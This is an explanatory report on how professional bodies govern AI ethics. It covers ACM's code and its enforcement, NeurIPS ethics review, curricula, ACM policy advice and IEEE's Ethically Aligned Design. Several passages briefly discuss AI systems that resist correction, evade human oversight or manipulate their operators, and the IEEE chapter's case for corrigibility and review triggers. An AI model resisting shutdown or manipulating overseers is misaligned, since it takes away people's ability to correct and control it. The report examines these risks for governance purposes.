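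If the chair finds a violation, he or she recommends a remedy. Remedies include a letter of admonishment or counselling, a ban from conferences, a ban from publishing in ACM's journals and proceedings, suspension and expulsion. A member who does not accept the remedy can have a hearing before ACM's council, or before three councillors chosen at random if the chair offers that option. The council votes by secret ballot and can impose a remedy only if at least three-quarters of all its members agree. In 2022 the president decided appeals, but ACM now has an Appeals Committee. Members must appeal to it within 30 days and provide new material or other information that could change the decision.

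A publication ban would hurt an academic far more than an engineer at a company, because many computing researchers publish through ACM. The procedure covers only members of ACM and its special interest groups.

The procedure is also badly suited to serious harm from AI. The chair and the chief executive can turn down any complaint, including one in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest" or one already before a court or a government investigator. An AI system that injured many people would almost certainly involve an employer, a regulator or a lawsuit, and usually all three. ACM would have good reason to wait for the others to finish, and by then its decision would add little.

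Outsiders cannot tell whether, or how often, ACM has used these powers over AI. ACM keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, but it may announce a sanction to its members. According to Communications of the ACM, some people argue that ACM's central place in computing gives it a responsibility to be more open about the violations it finds. A committee drafted a disclosure policy and presented it to members in ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023).

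### Does reading the Code change decisions?

ACM intends the Code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and paid a survey company to find 105 US developers with at least five years' experience.

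All participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM Code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text in another tab.

Both groups then responded to the same 11 scenarios in random order, choosing between two actions or marking themselves unsure. McNamara and colleagues took some scenarios from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum and others from an older study of company codes. Two scenarios resembled recent scandals, one over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests and the other over an engineer's removal of self-driving car files from Waymo. In the Waymo scenario, participants could copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the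 office.

The Code made no statistically significant difference to responses in any scenario, among either students or professionals. In the Waymo scenario, 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code would have copied the data, compared with 6 of the 56 who did not see it. McNamara and colleagues had tracked the students' use of the web page, and they got the same result when they repeated the tests without the two students who had apparently not looked at it properly.

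This experiment is the best available evidence on the ACM Code, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the Code adds to a general reminder, rather than its effect compared with no reminder at all.

The sample was also small. By a rough calculation, an experiment with groups of 49 and 56 people could reliably detect a difference only if the Code shifted about 27 per cent of the professionals from one answer to the other, and the correction for running many tests raises that figure further. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of professionals who saw the Code chose the first action, against 50 per cent of those who did not. That gap was not significant after the correction and may well be due to chance, but a real effect of that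 size would matter in practice, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge the limited sample size and note that they measured what people said they would do. Participants read the Code once, minutes before answering, and had no deadline or boss to consider. The scenarios covered matters such as data collection, code quality and honesty with customers, not the risks of AI. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the Code affects a student who discusses it throughout a degree, or an engineer who uses it to argue against releasing an unsafe model. Several studies of codes in other professions found fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

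A more encouraging side result of the experiment was that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were more willing to write the software (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases might work better than giving them a code of ethics. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

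After the experiment, Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university where the team worked, that it was still admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date. The evidence in favor of the Code is thinner. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* reports that a young programmer who had read the Code now knew what to tell a boss who made a certain kind of request again. A single comment proves nothing about programmers in general, but it suggests that the Code may help people who already want to refuse something, an effect the experiment could not detect.

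### Japan's guidelines

JSAI set up an ethics committee in 2014. The committee drafted a code in 2016, discussed it publicly at the annual meeting that June, collected comments online and revised it by December. The board of directors approved the revised code in 2017 as *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*.

The nine articles are short and deal with AI more directly than the ACM Code does. Under article 5, members acknowledge "their responsibility in keeping AI under control" and commit to always paying attention to safety and controllability. Article 6 forbids false or unclear claims and requires members to explain the technical limits of AI systems truthfully. Article 7 requires members to check the effects of the AI they develop and to warn all of society effectively of any potential danger they identify. It also provides that people who discover and report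 misuse should suffer no loss for doing so.

Article 9 extends the guidelines to AI systems, which must follow the same policies as JSAI's members to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". This makes little sense as a rule, because an AI system cannot join JSAI or answer a complaint, and the article does not state who would be responsible if the system broke the guidelines.

In *The Ethics Committee, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI)*, Matsuo (2017), the committee's chair, explained that the committee intended article 9 to start a discussion about what being a member of society means and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical guidelines. He compared the article with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and thought the idea would appeal in a country where people had grown up with the friendly robots Astro Boy and Doraemon.

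Matsuo also acknowledged that the committee had no pressing plan to check whether research or submitted papers conformed to the guidelines, though it would consider a practical procedure if most members and the public wanted one. He quoted with approval a panellist who thought it important to let the public know that AI researchers "are not mad scientists". The guidelines were therefore partly public relations. Given those modest aims, the lack of a penalty isn't a failure, but JSAI's members could ignore the duty to keep AI under control without hearing from the committee.

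### What students should learn

A code mostly reaches people who have already joined a profession. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023, published in 2024) is aimed at the universities that train people for it. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society issued the previous version in 2013. AAAI took part for the first time in CS2023, according to the three associations' *Introduction to CS2023* (2024).

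AAAI had a small formal role, nominating two of the steering committee's 17 members, while ACM and the IEEE Computer Society each appointed a co-chair. In all, 94 people from 17 countries worked on the guidelines, including those on the committees for individual subjects (ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI, *Principles and Processes*, 2024).

CS2023 divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas. Each has a core that every graduate should learn, and most have further topics for students who study the area in depth. The table gives the teaching hours that the curriculum's *Body of Knowledge* lists for five areas.

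| Knowledge area | Core hours for everyone | Further hours for in-depth study |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and statistical foundations | 55 | 145 |
| Software development fundamentals | 43 | none listed |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 18 | 14 |
| Artificial intelligence | 12 | 18 |
| Security | 6 | 35 |

Society, ethics and the profession takes up 18 of the roughly 270 core hours, or about 7 per cent, which is more than AI takes up. Those hours cover the whole of computing, including privacy, intellectual property and professional communication, so only part of that time is spent on AI.

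One of the AI area's 12 units covers applications and social effects, including fairness, explainability, privacy and human oversight. None is devoted to AI safety. Human oversight is the topic closest to the problem of losing control, which does not appear to be a core topic itself. A student could therefore complete everything CS2023 recommends without hearing the argument that a capable system might resist correction.

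There are reasonable grounds for leaving out loss of control. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the task force deliberately kept the core to a minimum because the discipline keeps growing and no degree can teach all of it. Researchers also disagree about loss of control, and a curriculum committee might sensibly prefer settled material. But the previous edition lasted ten years. If this one lasts as long, its advice on AI will still be in use in 2033, though ACM chose most of the steering committee in 2021, before ChatGPT's public release.

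Universities can ignore CS2023's recommendations or choose which areas to emphasise. Those that want to keep their accreditation have a stronger reason to teach ethics. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025), a review of ethics requirements in computer science degrees, notes that ABET, the main US accreditor of engineering and computing courses, requires degrees to cover computing's effects on individuals and society and to prepare students to take ethical and legal principles into account. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society help to shape ABET's computing criteria through a joint body, where they could push for more specific wording on AI.

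### NeurIPS and the impact statements of 2020

NeurIPS, like IJCAI, has no individual members, so its rules apply to people who submit papers, review them or organise the conference. This large group includes many researchers who belong to no association. The organisers enforce the rules through their power to reject papers.

In 2018 a group of early-career researchers convened by ACM and led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers should expect computing papers to discuss negative effects as well as benefits. NeurIPS adopted a version of this in 2020, requiring every paper to include a section on its possible consequences for society, both good and bad. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply.

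The conference also piloted an ethics review that year under Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Technical reviewers could flag papers for a group of ethics experts to examine. The changes drew praise and criticism, and researchers disagreed about whether such rules should exist and how to apply them.

Two groups studied what the authors had written. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, sorted the contents of a sample of 300 statements into themes. Authors differed in how specific they were, how certain they sounded and whether they stressed benefits or harms. They wrote about subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. The analysis shows that the requirement led researchers to write about a wide range of consequences, but the variety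 suggests that they had no shared idea of what the conference wanted.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 papers at the 2020 conference. It compared how fully authors from different countries, types of employer and research subjects had engaged with the task, and how willing they were to discuss harms as well as benefits. It concluded that a conference needs to give authors the right incentives, clear guidance and an open process with room for discussion, little of which came with the 2020 requirement.

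Both studies examined only texts, so neither could show whether writing a statement led anyone to change or abandon a project. The collection also excluded papers that the conference rejected, so the least careful statements may be missing.

### From statement to checklist

The organisers reviewed the requirement after one year, drawing partly on a survey of authors, and replaced it. From 2021, authors completed a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social effects, and no longer had to write a separate impact section. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) introduced guidance to help authors and reviewers consider the ethics of their work. The conference also allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds alone.

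*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) lists four conferences besides NeurIPS, covering machine learning, computer vision and language processing, that had taken steps to set ethical expectations. The chairs of the 2022 review, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, wrote in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022) that it was meant to make authors and reviewers more aware of ethics and so improve research practice generally.

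NeurIPS turned its guidance into a formal Code of Ethics in 2023. That year reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77 per cent of submissions, compared with 474, or 4.37 per cent, in 2022, according to NeurIPS (2023). The chairs were pleased to see fewer flagged papers on datasets and benchmarks, even though such submissions had more than doubled. This could mean that authors had learned to avoid problems. But the chairs had also updated the instructions to reviewers that year, and a stricter standard for flagging would also lower the rate.

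### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) sets few outright prohibitions in its handbook for that year's conference. It does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but a method of tracking moving objects that an army could also use could still be accepted, because of the word "primary". It also prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. For most other harms, including discrimination, surveillance and deception, researchers must consider the danger, disclose it and in some cases take steps to reduce it.

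A paper goes through the following steps:

1. The authors complete the checklist. They should consider possible harm, and may discuss it anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counts towards the limit of nine pages.
2. Technical reviewers read the paper and fill in a form. If they think there is a major ethical problem but need an expert's opinion, they flag the paper under one or more of eight headings, such as safety and security, privacy or human rights. If the problem is already clear to them, they report it directly to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews.
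3. Ethics reviewers examine the flagged paper, comment on its risks under the Code of Ethics and suggest ways to reduce them.
4. The authors see the comments without the ethics reviewers' names and can respond. The technical reviewers and the area chair see them too and take them into account.
5. Area chairs and senior area chairs make the initial decision. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the whole selection, can reject it on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality.
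6. If the conference accepts the paper, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics review.

The headings on the form follow the established concerns of AI ethics, and there is no separate heading for loss of control. A reviewer who thought a paper made it easier to build systems that evade human oversight could flag it under safety and security. The flag would be legitimate, because the handbook defines safety to include side effects as well as misuse, but nothing on the form would prompt a reviewer to think of it.

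NeurIPS can punish a violation even after publication by withdrawing the paper, informing the author's employer or barring the author from future conferences. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) stresses that ethics review itself is not disciplinary. The program committee rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds, doing so only for gross violations, and in past cases it gave the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

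### Objections to ethics review

Critics of the 2020 statements complained that they encouraged boilerplate, because authors had to write one even if they had nothing to say. The organisers responded with the checklist, which asks specific questions and gives examples. But a ticked box can be as uninformative as a boilerplate paragraph, and counting the discussion towards the page limit gives authors a reason to keep it short. NeurIPS tries to offset this by telling reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harm.

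Ethics reviewers take up to five papers each, so the conference would have needed at least 101 volunteers to review each of the 502 papers flagged in 2023 just once. At ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by conferences on language processing, the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* explain that too many flags burden the process and may hold up valuable research. The guidelines list common mistakes and require reviewers to justify each flag. NeurIPS similarly asks reviewers to request an ethics review only for a concern that would be grounds for rejection if it proved correct.

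Critics also doubt that the reviewers are qualified. Most technical reviewers have no training in ethics, and the 2026 ethics reviewers nominated themselves. At NeurIPS, technical reviewers only have to notice possible problems, and ethics reviewers only advise. This arrangement limits the damage a poor ethics review can do, but it helps much less with problems that nobody notices, because papers get an ethics review mainly when someone on the program committee flags them.

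The ethics review does change some papers. At a 2021 conference on language processing, the program chairs accepted seven papers conditionally, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Most of the conditions included clarifying how the researchers had treated human subjects and whether an institutional review board had approved the study. These corrections are useful, but they concern the treatment of participants, which reviewers can check against documents. They don't address what other people might do with the results, which reviewers would have to predict.

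A more basic weakness is that reviewers see a paper only after the research is finished, and NeurIPS allows authors to post it publicly before or during review. Rejection would therefore deny the authors a prestigious publication but would not keep the method secret. Companies can also release models without submitting a paper, so the rules have little effect on some of the most capable AI systems.

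The organisers could measure the effect of ethics review better than they have. NeurIPS regularly runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, and the one planned for 2026 is about reviewers' use of language models. In a similar experiment, organisers could give some randomly chosen authors more detailed questions about harm, then compare the papers they submit the following year with those from other authors.

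### AAAI and IJCAI

AAAI adapted its code of professional ethics from ACM's, and ACM's wording has since influenced people who may never have read the original. The European machine learning conference ECML PKDD, for example, acknowledges in its *Ethics* (2026) that it drew on the code of another conference, ICLR, and through it on AAAI's.

AAAI also co-sponsors the conference on AI, ethics and society with ACM. It first took place in 2018 alongside AAAI's main conference and brings computer scientists together with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. Nanayakkara and colleagues presented their study of impact statements there. The conference gives researchers on these subjects a respected place to publish, which they would otherwise find mostly outside computer science. It is less effective at informing AAAI's other members, because people with no interest in ethics can stay away.

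Tracks at the main conference have a better chance of reaching members. AAAI ran a special track on safe and robust AI in February 2023, two months before its presidents' letter called for more tracks of this kind, and its 2025 and 2026 conferences had one on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. AAAI allows authors to add an ethical statement but does not require one. Authors at AAAI can therefore ignore the subject more easily than authors at NeurIPS, who have to complete a checklist.

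IJCAI does little of its own to inform its community about AI risk. It has no members to whom a code could apply and has published no study comparable to AAAI's panels. Its paper template, like AAAI's, has a place for an optional ethical statement. Its track on AI for good covers projects that serve social goals such as better health or less poverty, not research on AI's risks. Outside researchers have organised workshops on AI safety at the conference since 2019, and IJCAI deserves some credit for accepting them. Attendees can learn a good deal about AI risk from the papers and workshops, but they have to seek these out themselves.

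## ACM's policy committees and their advice to governments

ACM has permanent committees that advise governments on computing. The Technology Policy Council coordinates this work worldwide. The US Technology Policy Committee deals with federal, state and local government, and the Europe Technology Policy Committee with the European Commission and other European authorities. ACM announced the council in September 2019 and put the two existing committees under it, according to Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019).

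### Members and staff

Biometric Update's *ACM launches Technology Policy Council to guide advocacy efforts* reported that the first council had a chair, seven academics and representatives of Google and Intel. Most members on a later list on ACM's website are also academics, but some of them have worked in government. Virgilio Almeida ran information technology policy for the Brazilian government from 2011 to 2015, and Latanya Sweeney was chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission in 2014. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, chaired the council in 2024–25 and co-chaired it with Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University the following year.

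The US committee had about 200 members in mid-2024 (Medsker, 2024, *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee*). The Europe committee had 14 voting members and 166 non-voting general members (Hankin, 2024, *ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee Activity Report July 2023-June 2024*). Together, the two committees make up less than 0.4 per cent of ACM's roughly 100,000 members.

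These members are volunteers with few paid staff to support them. Tom Romanoff, a policy director, coordinates the work through the council, according to Knowledgespeak, a news service for academic publishers. The Europe committee also pays a part-time consultant to promote its papers and keep in touch with EU policymakers.

### How a statement is approved

The US committee's current rules are in ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025). A statement or consultation response goes through three steps:

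1. A subcommittee writes the draft. Any ACM member in good standing can join a subcommittee with the approval of the committee's chair.
2. The US committee reviews the draft and comments on it.
3. The committee's Executive Committee and ACM's management give final approval.

The Executive Committee has five ordinary members: the chair, the vice chair, the previous chair and two members-at-large. ACM's president appoints the chair and vice chair, who then choose the members-at-large. ACM's members elect the president, so they have an indirect say in who approves a statement, but general members of the US committee have no vote.

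Volunteers had more influence under ACM's *Operating Procedures of the U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (2021) than under the 2025 rules. Under the earlier procedures, the membership elected the members-at-large, and positions needed approval from either a simple majority of a larger leadership group or two-thirds of a smaller one. The smaller group had to make any decision due within 72 hours. It had seven members in 2023–24, so five people could approve an urgent position. The 2025 rules set no voting threshold or deadline. They also require management's approval, which may catch mistakes but gives paid executives a veto over what the volunteers write.

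A text approved in this way carries the committee's name. Only ACM's council or executive committee can adopt a policy statement for the whole society. ACM asks readers to attribute other texts to the committee that produced them, but journalists often shorten the committee's name to "ACM". Because the committees are authorised to take positions, their statements have more official standing than the letter AAAI's presidents signed in 2023, but they don't show what most computing professionals think.

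### Three sets of principles

The US committee's predecessor published seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability in January 2017, and the Europe committee endorsed them that year. The principles were a response to the growing use of software to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. The two committees replaced these principles in 2022. In June 2023, ACM issued further principles for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

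| Year | Principles |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Awareness of bias and harm; access and redress; accountability; explanation; data provenance; auditability; validation and testing |
| 2022 | Legitimacy and competency; minimising harm; security and privacy; transparency; interpretability and explainability; maintainability; contestability and auditability; accountability and responsibility; limiting environmental impacts |
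| 2023 | Limits on deployment and use; ownership; personal data control; correctability; plus four adapted from 2022 on transparency, auditability and contestability, environmental impact, and security and privacy |

The 2017 statement's most demanding idea was that institutions should be held responsible for decisions made by their algorithms, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. A bank, for example, could not excuse a discriminatory refusal by pointing to the complexity of its software. The committees only encouraged institutions to explain algorithmic decisions.

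In a 2022 statement, the committees turned to the more basic question of whether anyone should build a system at all. Its "legitimacy and competency" principle requires designers to have expertise in the field where people will use the system and a scientific basis for its intended use. This would rule out a program meant to identify criminals from their faces, however carefully its makers had tested and documented it. Biometric Update's *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems* notes that the statement also included four recommendations on processing data to counter bias.

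The 2023 principles dealt more directly with law. ACM wanted governments to use existing or revised law to limit generative AI where necessary to minimise harm. It opposed letting any high-risk system operate without adequate safeguards, including human involvement. It also said that people should be able to keep their personal data out of training, and that providers should maintain public lists of their systems' errors. Unlike the two earlier statements, the principles warned that generative AI could cause catastrophic harm.

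### Citations and influence

ACM sent these principles to officials, but it is hard to show that officials changed anything because of them. In 2021 the US committee attached the 2017 statement to ACM's comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was planning a framework for managing AI risk. NIST's 2023 framework covers accountability, transparency and explainability, as ACM's principles do. But DeFranco and Biersmith trace the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI to an international technical specification. Many other organisations had published similar principles by 2021, so the overlap is poor evidence of ACM's influence.

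According to ACM, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers cited both the 2017 principles and a white paper by ACM's Europe committee in a report on cybersecurity. The citation shows that the advisers or their staff knew of the principles, but not whether the principles changed their recommendations.

The most likely example of real influence is a smaller change from 2023–24, when, according to Hankin, the Europe committee "successfully proposed" that the Commission's scientific advice service address explainability in a major policy document that had not mentioned it. His account is more persuasive than a citation because it describes a request followed by a change. But Hankin chaired the committee and does not name the document, so outsiders would struggle to check whether others had made the same request.

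Governments may also have influenced ACM. The 2023 principles suggest ranking AI systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed a law based on such a ranking.

### Answers to consultations

Medsker lists eleven policy documents that the US committee issued between July 2023 and June 2024. Seven were about AI, and six of those went to government bodies. The table shows five of these and one from the Europe committee. The last column gives the recipient's next step, which may have been unrelated to ACM's comments.

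| Date of comment | Committee | Recipient and subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2023 | US | Food and Drug Administration: AI in drug development | Draft guidance in January 2025 |
| 15 October 2023 | US | Federal Election Commission: deceptive AI in campaigns | Commission declined to write a new rule in September 2024 |
| 24 October 2023 | US | State and Commerce departments: G7 principles for advanced AI | G7 published the principles six days later |
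| 21 November 2023 | Europe | EU–US Trade and Technology Council: shared AI vocabulary | Second edition in April 2024 |
| 29 November 2023 | US | Copyright Office: AI and copyright | Reports from July 2024 onwards |
| 5 December 2023 | US | Office of Management and Budget: federal agencies' use of AI | Final memo in March 2024, replaced in April 2025 |

ACM's US committee sent its sixth comment on AI, about national AI priorities, to the White House science office. A committee may have little time to influence a text. In the G7 case, officials from seven governments had six days to read the US committee's comments and agree on changes, so the comments probably had little effect on the final text.

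In summer 2025, ACM (2025) reported to its members that its Europe committee's recommendations had influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the code that July, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers severe risks from the most advanced models, including loss of control. The drafting process had hundreds of participants, so showing which changes came from ACM would require comparing successive drafts with its submissions.

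The committee also made recommendations that year on climate disclosure under the AI Act and on greener data centres. The Act already required providers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption. ACM had added environmental impact to its principles in 2022, and these recommendations continued that concern.

ACM held a session on AI in finance at a UN conference on development finance in Seville in mid-2025. Medsker had written the year before that he hoped for an invitation. The session's themes included digital exclusion and the unintended harm that poorly governed systems can do. ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis, told Computer Weekly that the association had not historically recognised how much computing professionals could affect global development.

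Most of this advice deals with present harms. None of the eleven US documents has a title about loss of control or AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). The US committee's closest activity that year was an April 2024 webinar on autonomous weapons. One likely reason is that agencies set the questions. The Copyright Office, for example, asks about copyright, and a committee that mainly answers consultations will take up loss of control when a government asks about it. But the committees can also publish statements without being asked, and the 2023 warning about catastrophic harm gave them an obvious subject.

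### The session at the India summit

Dignum and Matthews hosted an ACM session at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Dignum opened by arguing that AI safety had become too technical. She called tools such as model alignment and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, crucial but insufficient. She argued that AI systems do harm because they are "embedded in institutional, economic and political systems", not simply because of flaws in a model or its data. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) has a summary and transcript.

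Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, described safety as protecting people as well as systems. Jibu Elias, an Indian researcher and activist, gave examples of harm that testing the model alone would miss. Major AI systems do not cover the languages of some tribal communities, and data centres draw groundwater in regions already short of it. Sara Hooker, co-founder of Adaption Labs, doubted that any system could be safe for everyone. She wanted providers to disclose which languages they had covered and what they had not tested.

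Ioannidis disagreed with part of the argument. He separated the safety of AI from the safety of its use, and said there was "no social issue in the safety of the technology itself". He thought governments should regulate the data that goes into a system and how people use it, but not its technical development. The distinction works for a face-recognition program that is harmless in a photo album but dangerous when secret police use it. It works less well for a system that evades its developers' control, because the danger would begin before anyone chose a use for it.

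A related weakness of Dignum's position is that a government could accept all of it and still not know whether the technical safeguards work. Institutions matter for loss of control too, because they decide whether a company tests a model properly and whether anyone can stop its release. But the session offered little on the safeguards themselves. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, came closest by proposing a science of measuring AI's effects on society. She also complained that almost all the leaders who had spoken at the summit the day before were men.

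Romanoff polled the audience several times by show of hands and found more support for AI safety in general than for enforcing it. He cited what he called a "49-51% rule", that meaningful regulation comes only once more than half of those with political influence want it. The audience had chosen to attend a session on AI governance, so the results are weak evidence of what voters or legislators think. The panellists planned to write a joint report, and no government made a commitment at the session.

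UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, is helping Mozambique draft its strategy, and Chemane thanked Dignum as the leading expert on the team. This is a more direct connection between ACM's leaders and a government, although Dignum had that role through UNESCO, not ACM.

### Does the permanent model work?

A standing committee can respond quickly when an agency asks for advice. The Office of Management and Budget gave the public about five weeks to comment on its draft AI guidance in late 2023. An association that first had to choose a panel, agree on its remit and arrange meetings would probably have missed the deadline. AAAI's 2025 panel worked for most of a year, which suits a broad study of the field but is too long for a consultation. A standing committee can also keep in contact with officials between consultations. The Europe committee's consultant stays in touch with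 the European Parliament's technology assessment body, and the committee helps plan the programme of a forum where it can meet members of the Parliament.

Some of ACM's advice is too general to settle a decision. An official who reads that systems should be auditable still has to decide who audits them, how often and at whose expense. ACM justifies this restraint by saying that it provides nonpartisan, technology-neutral advice. It also publishes TechBriefs, short bulletins meant to inform policymakers without advocating a particular policy. Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, co-wrote the one on generative AI in 2023.

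According to ACM's announcement, the US committee gave specific advice in June 2020, when it called for an immediate suspension of facial recognition wherever the technology would foreseeably damage established rights. Biometric Update later described this as a push for a ban, but the wording allowed harmless uses. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped or paused sales of the technology to police earlier that month, so the committee's call could not have prompted their decisions.

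ACM took more than five years to revise its 2017 principles, but it published its principles on generative AI about seven months after ChatGPT's release.

The objection that few officials notice TechBriefs is harder to answer. *ACM Technology Policy Council TechBriefs Committee FY 2024 Annual Report* (Shapiro, 2024) gives a total of over 61,000 downloads by mid-2024, roughly 6,000 for each of the first ten issues, but these may have come from students as easily as from ministers' advisers. Shapiro, who chaired the committee, wanted better connections with policymakers' staff. He also acknowledged that its members were disproportionately "older, Western, academic, male, and white", a serious limitation for bulletins meant for readers worldwide.

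Medsker's section on "outcomes of note" lists social media posts, newsletters, interviews and webinars, but no policy changes. ACM could make its influence much easier to judge by publishing, for each consultation, what it asked for and what the agency did. For 2024–25, Hankin planned to spend more of the Europe committee's travel budget on meeting senior Commission staff in person. Such private meetings may well be more effective than another set of principles, but outsiders will find them even harder to trace than written comments.

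## IEEE's ethics standards and their route into law

ACM's policy committees advise officials on what rules should contain. IEEE can also write technical standards that rules may refer to. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), had over 1,900 active standards in 2019, many of them for purposes such as making different companies' equipment work together. In 2016 it began developing standards for the ethical design of AI systems. Several of the people involved were also writing a book of principles at the time.

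### Ethically Aligned Design

Volunteers published the first draft of IEEE's book *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016. More than a hundred people contributed to its eight chapters, which covered subjects ranging from personal data to autonomous weapons. IEEE invited comments until the following March and received over 200 pages. A second draft in December 2017 added five subjects and drew another 300 pages of comments. By then the project had 13 committees, with several hundred members from universities, companies, civil society and government, according to Futurism's *The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Issues Guide on AI Ethics*.

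Anyone could ask to take part in the work on *Ethically Aligned Design*. In 2019 IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Now Available Ethically Aligned Design First Edition* invited readers to join an "open community" of over 2,000 experts. Open recruitment brought in philosophers and lawyers whom an engineering society would not normally reach. But it also meant that the authors already cared about AI ethics, so the book is poor evidence of what IEEE's members in general think. The executive committee included Francesca Rossi, who later led AAAI, and Virginia Dignum, who later led ACM's Technology Policy Council.

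The 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* sets out eight principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse and competence. Some are very demanding. For example, the basis of any particular decision by an AI system "should always be discoverable", which nobody can reliably achieve with a large language model. ACM's 2017 principles only encouraged explanations.

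The book's official standing is ambiguous. IEEE SA's Board of Governors passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" it to businesses, governments and the public, but the book carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy. A civil servant could fairly cite the book as guidance endorsed by IEEE's standards body, but could not fairly attribute any one of its recommendations to IEEE.

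### The missing chapter on advanced AI

The 2016 draft had a chapter on artificial general intelligence and "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2019 Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the committee responsible. Both organisations had worked on the risk of losing control of AI before most AI researchers took it seriously, and IEEE's open recruitment let them take part.

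The chapter's main argument was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, and that safety may be difficult to add afterwards. It compared the problem with an early choice in the programming language C, which stored text in a way that saved memory but created a weakness that attackers have exploited ever since.

The committee therefore wanted developers to build systems that are "safe by design". A system would not qualify if it had strong reasons to manipulate its operators and only its developers' restrictions prevented it from doing so. Restrictions and monitoring should serve as a backup. The committee also wanted systems to be "corrigible", meaning they let their operators shut them down or modify them.

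Its most practical recommendation was that review boards of impartial experts follow each project from the start. Developers would agree in advance which events required a special review, such as a system performing far better than expected, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. AI companies adopted similar triggers in their own safety policies from 2023, though there is no evidence that they took the idea from IEEE.

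IEEE left the chapters on advanced AI, autonomous weapons and extended reality out of the 2019 edition "for timing reasons", and wrote that it might publish them once they had passed review. The review also considered how mature each chapter was, whether it agreed with IEEE's existing policy statements, and whether IEEE needed to stay neutral on subjects where it might later become active. Chapters on weapons and superintelligence would have had more trouble meeting those criteria than one on personal data, though timing may be the whole explanation.

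### How an IEEE standard is made

*Ethically Aligned Design* has no binding force, even on its authors. IEEE's standards are voluntary too, but they go through a much stricter procedure, which IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* and IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* set out:

1. **Project request.** A standards committee, usually part of one of IEEE's technical societies, submits a request describing the planned standard. If the Standards Board approves it, the committee has four years to finish, and can ask for more time.
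2. **Working group.** Volunteers write the draft in meetings open to anyone interested. In most cases they take part as individuals. Some projects instead use the "entity method", in which companies, universities and agencies take part as organisations and must pay for membership to vote.
3. **Ballot.** IEEE SA invites interested people to join a separate balloting group. Voters must belong to IEEE SA or pay a fee for that ballot. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of those voting for or against must approve. The working group has to answer every comment, and substantive changes go back to the voters. For the first 60 days members of the public can comment too, but they have no vote.
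4. **Final approval.** The Standards Board checks that the committee followed the procedure and dealt with objections. Approval takes 75 per cent of the voting members present. IEEE then publishes the standard.
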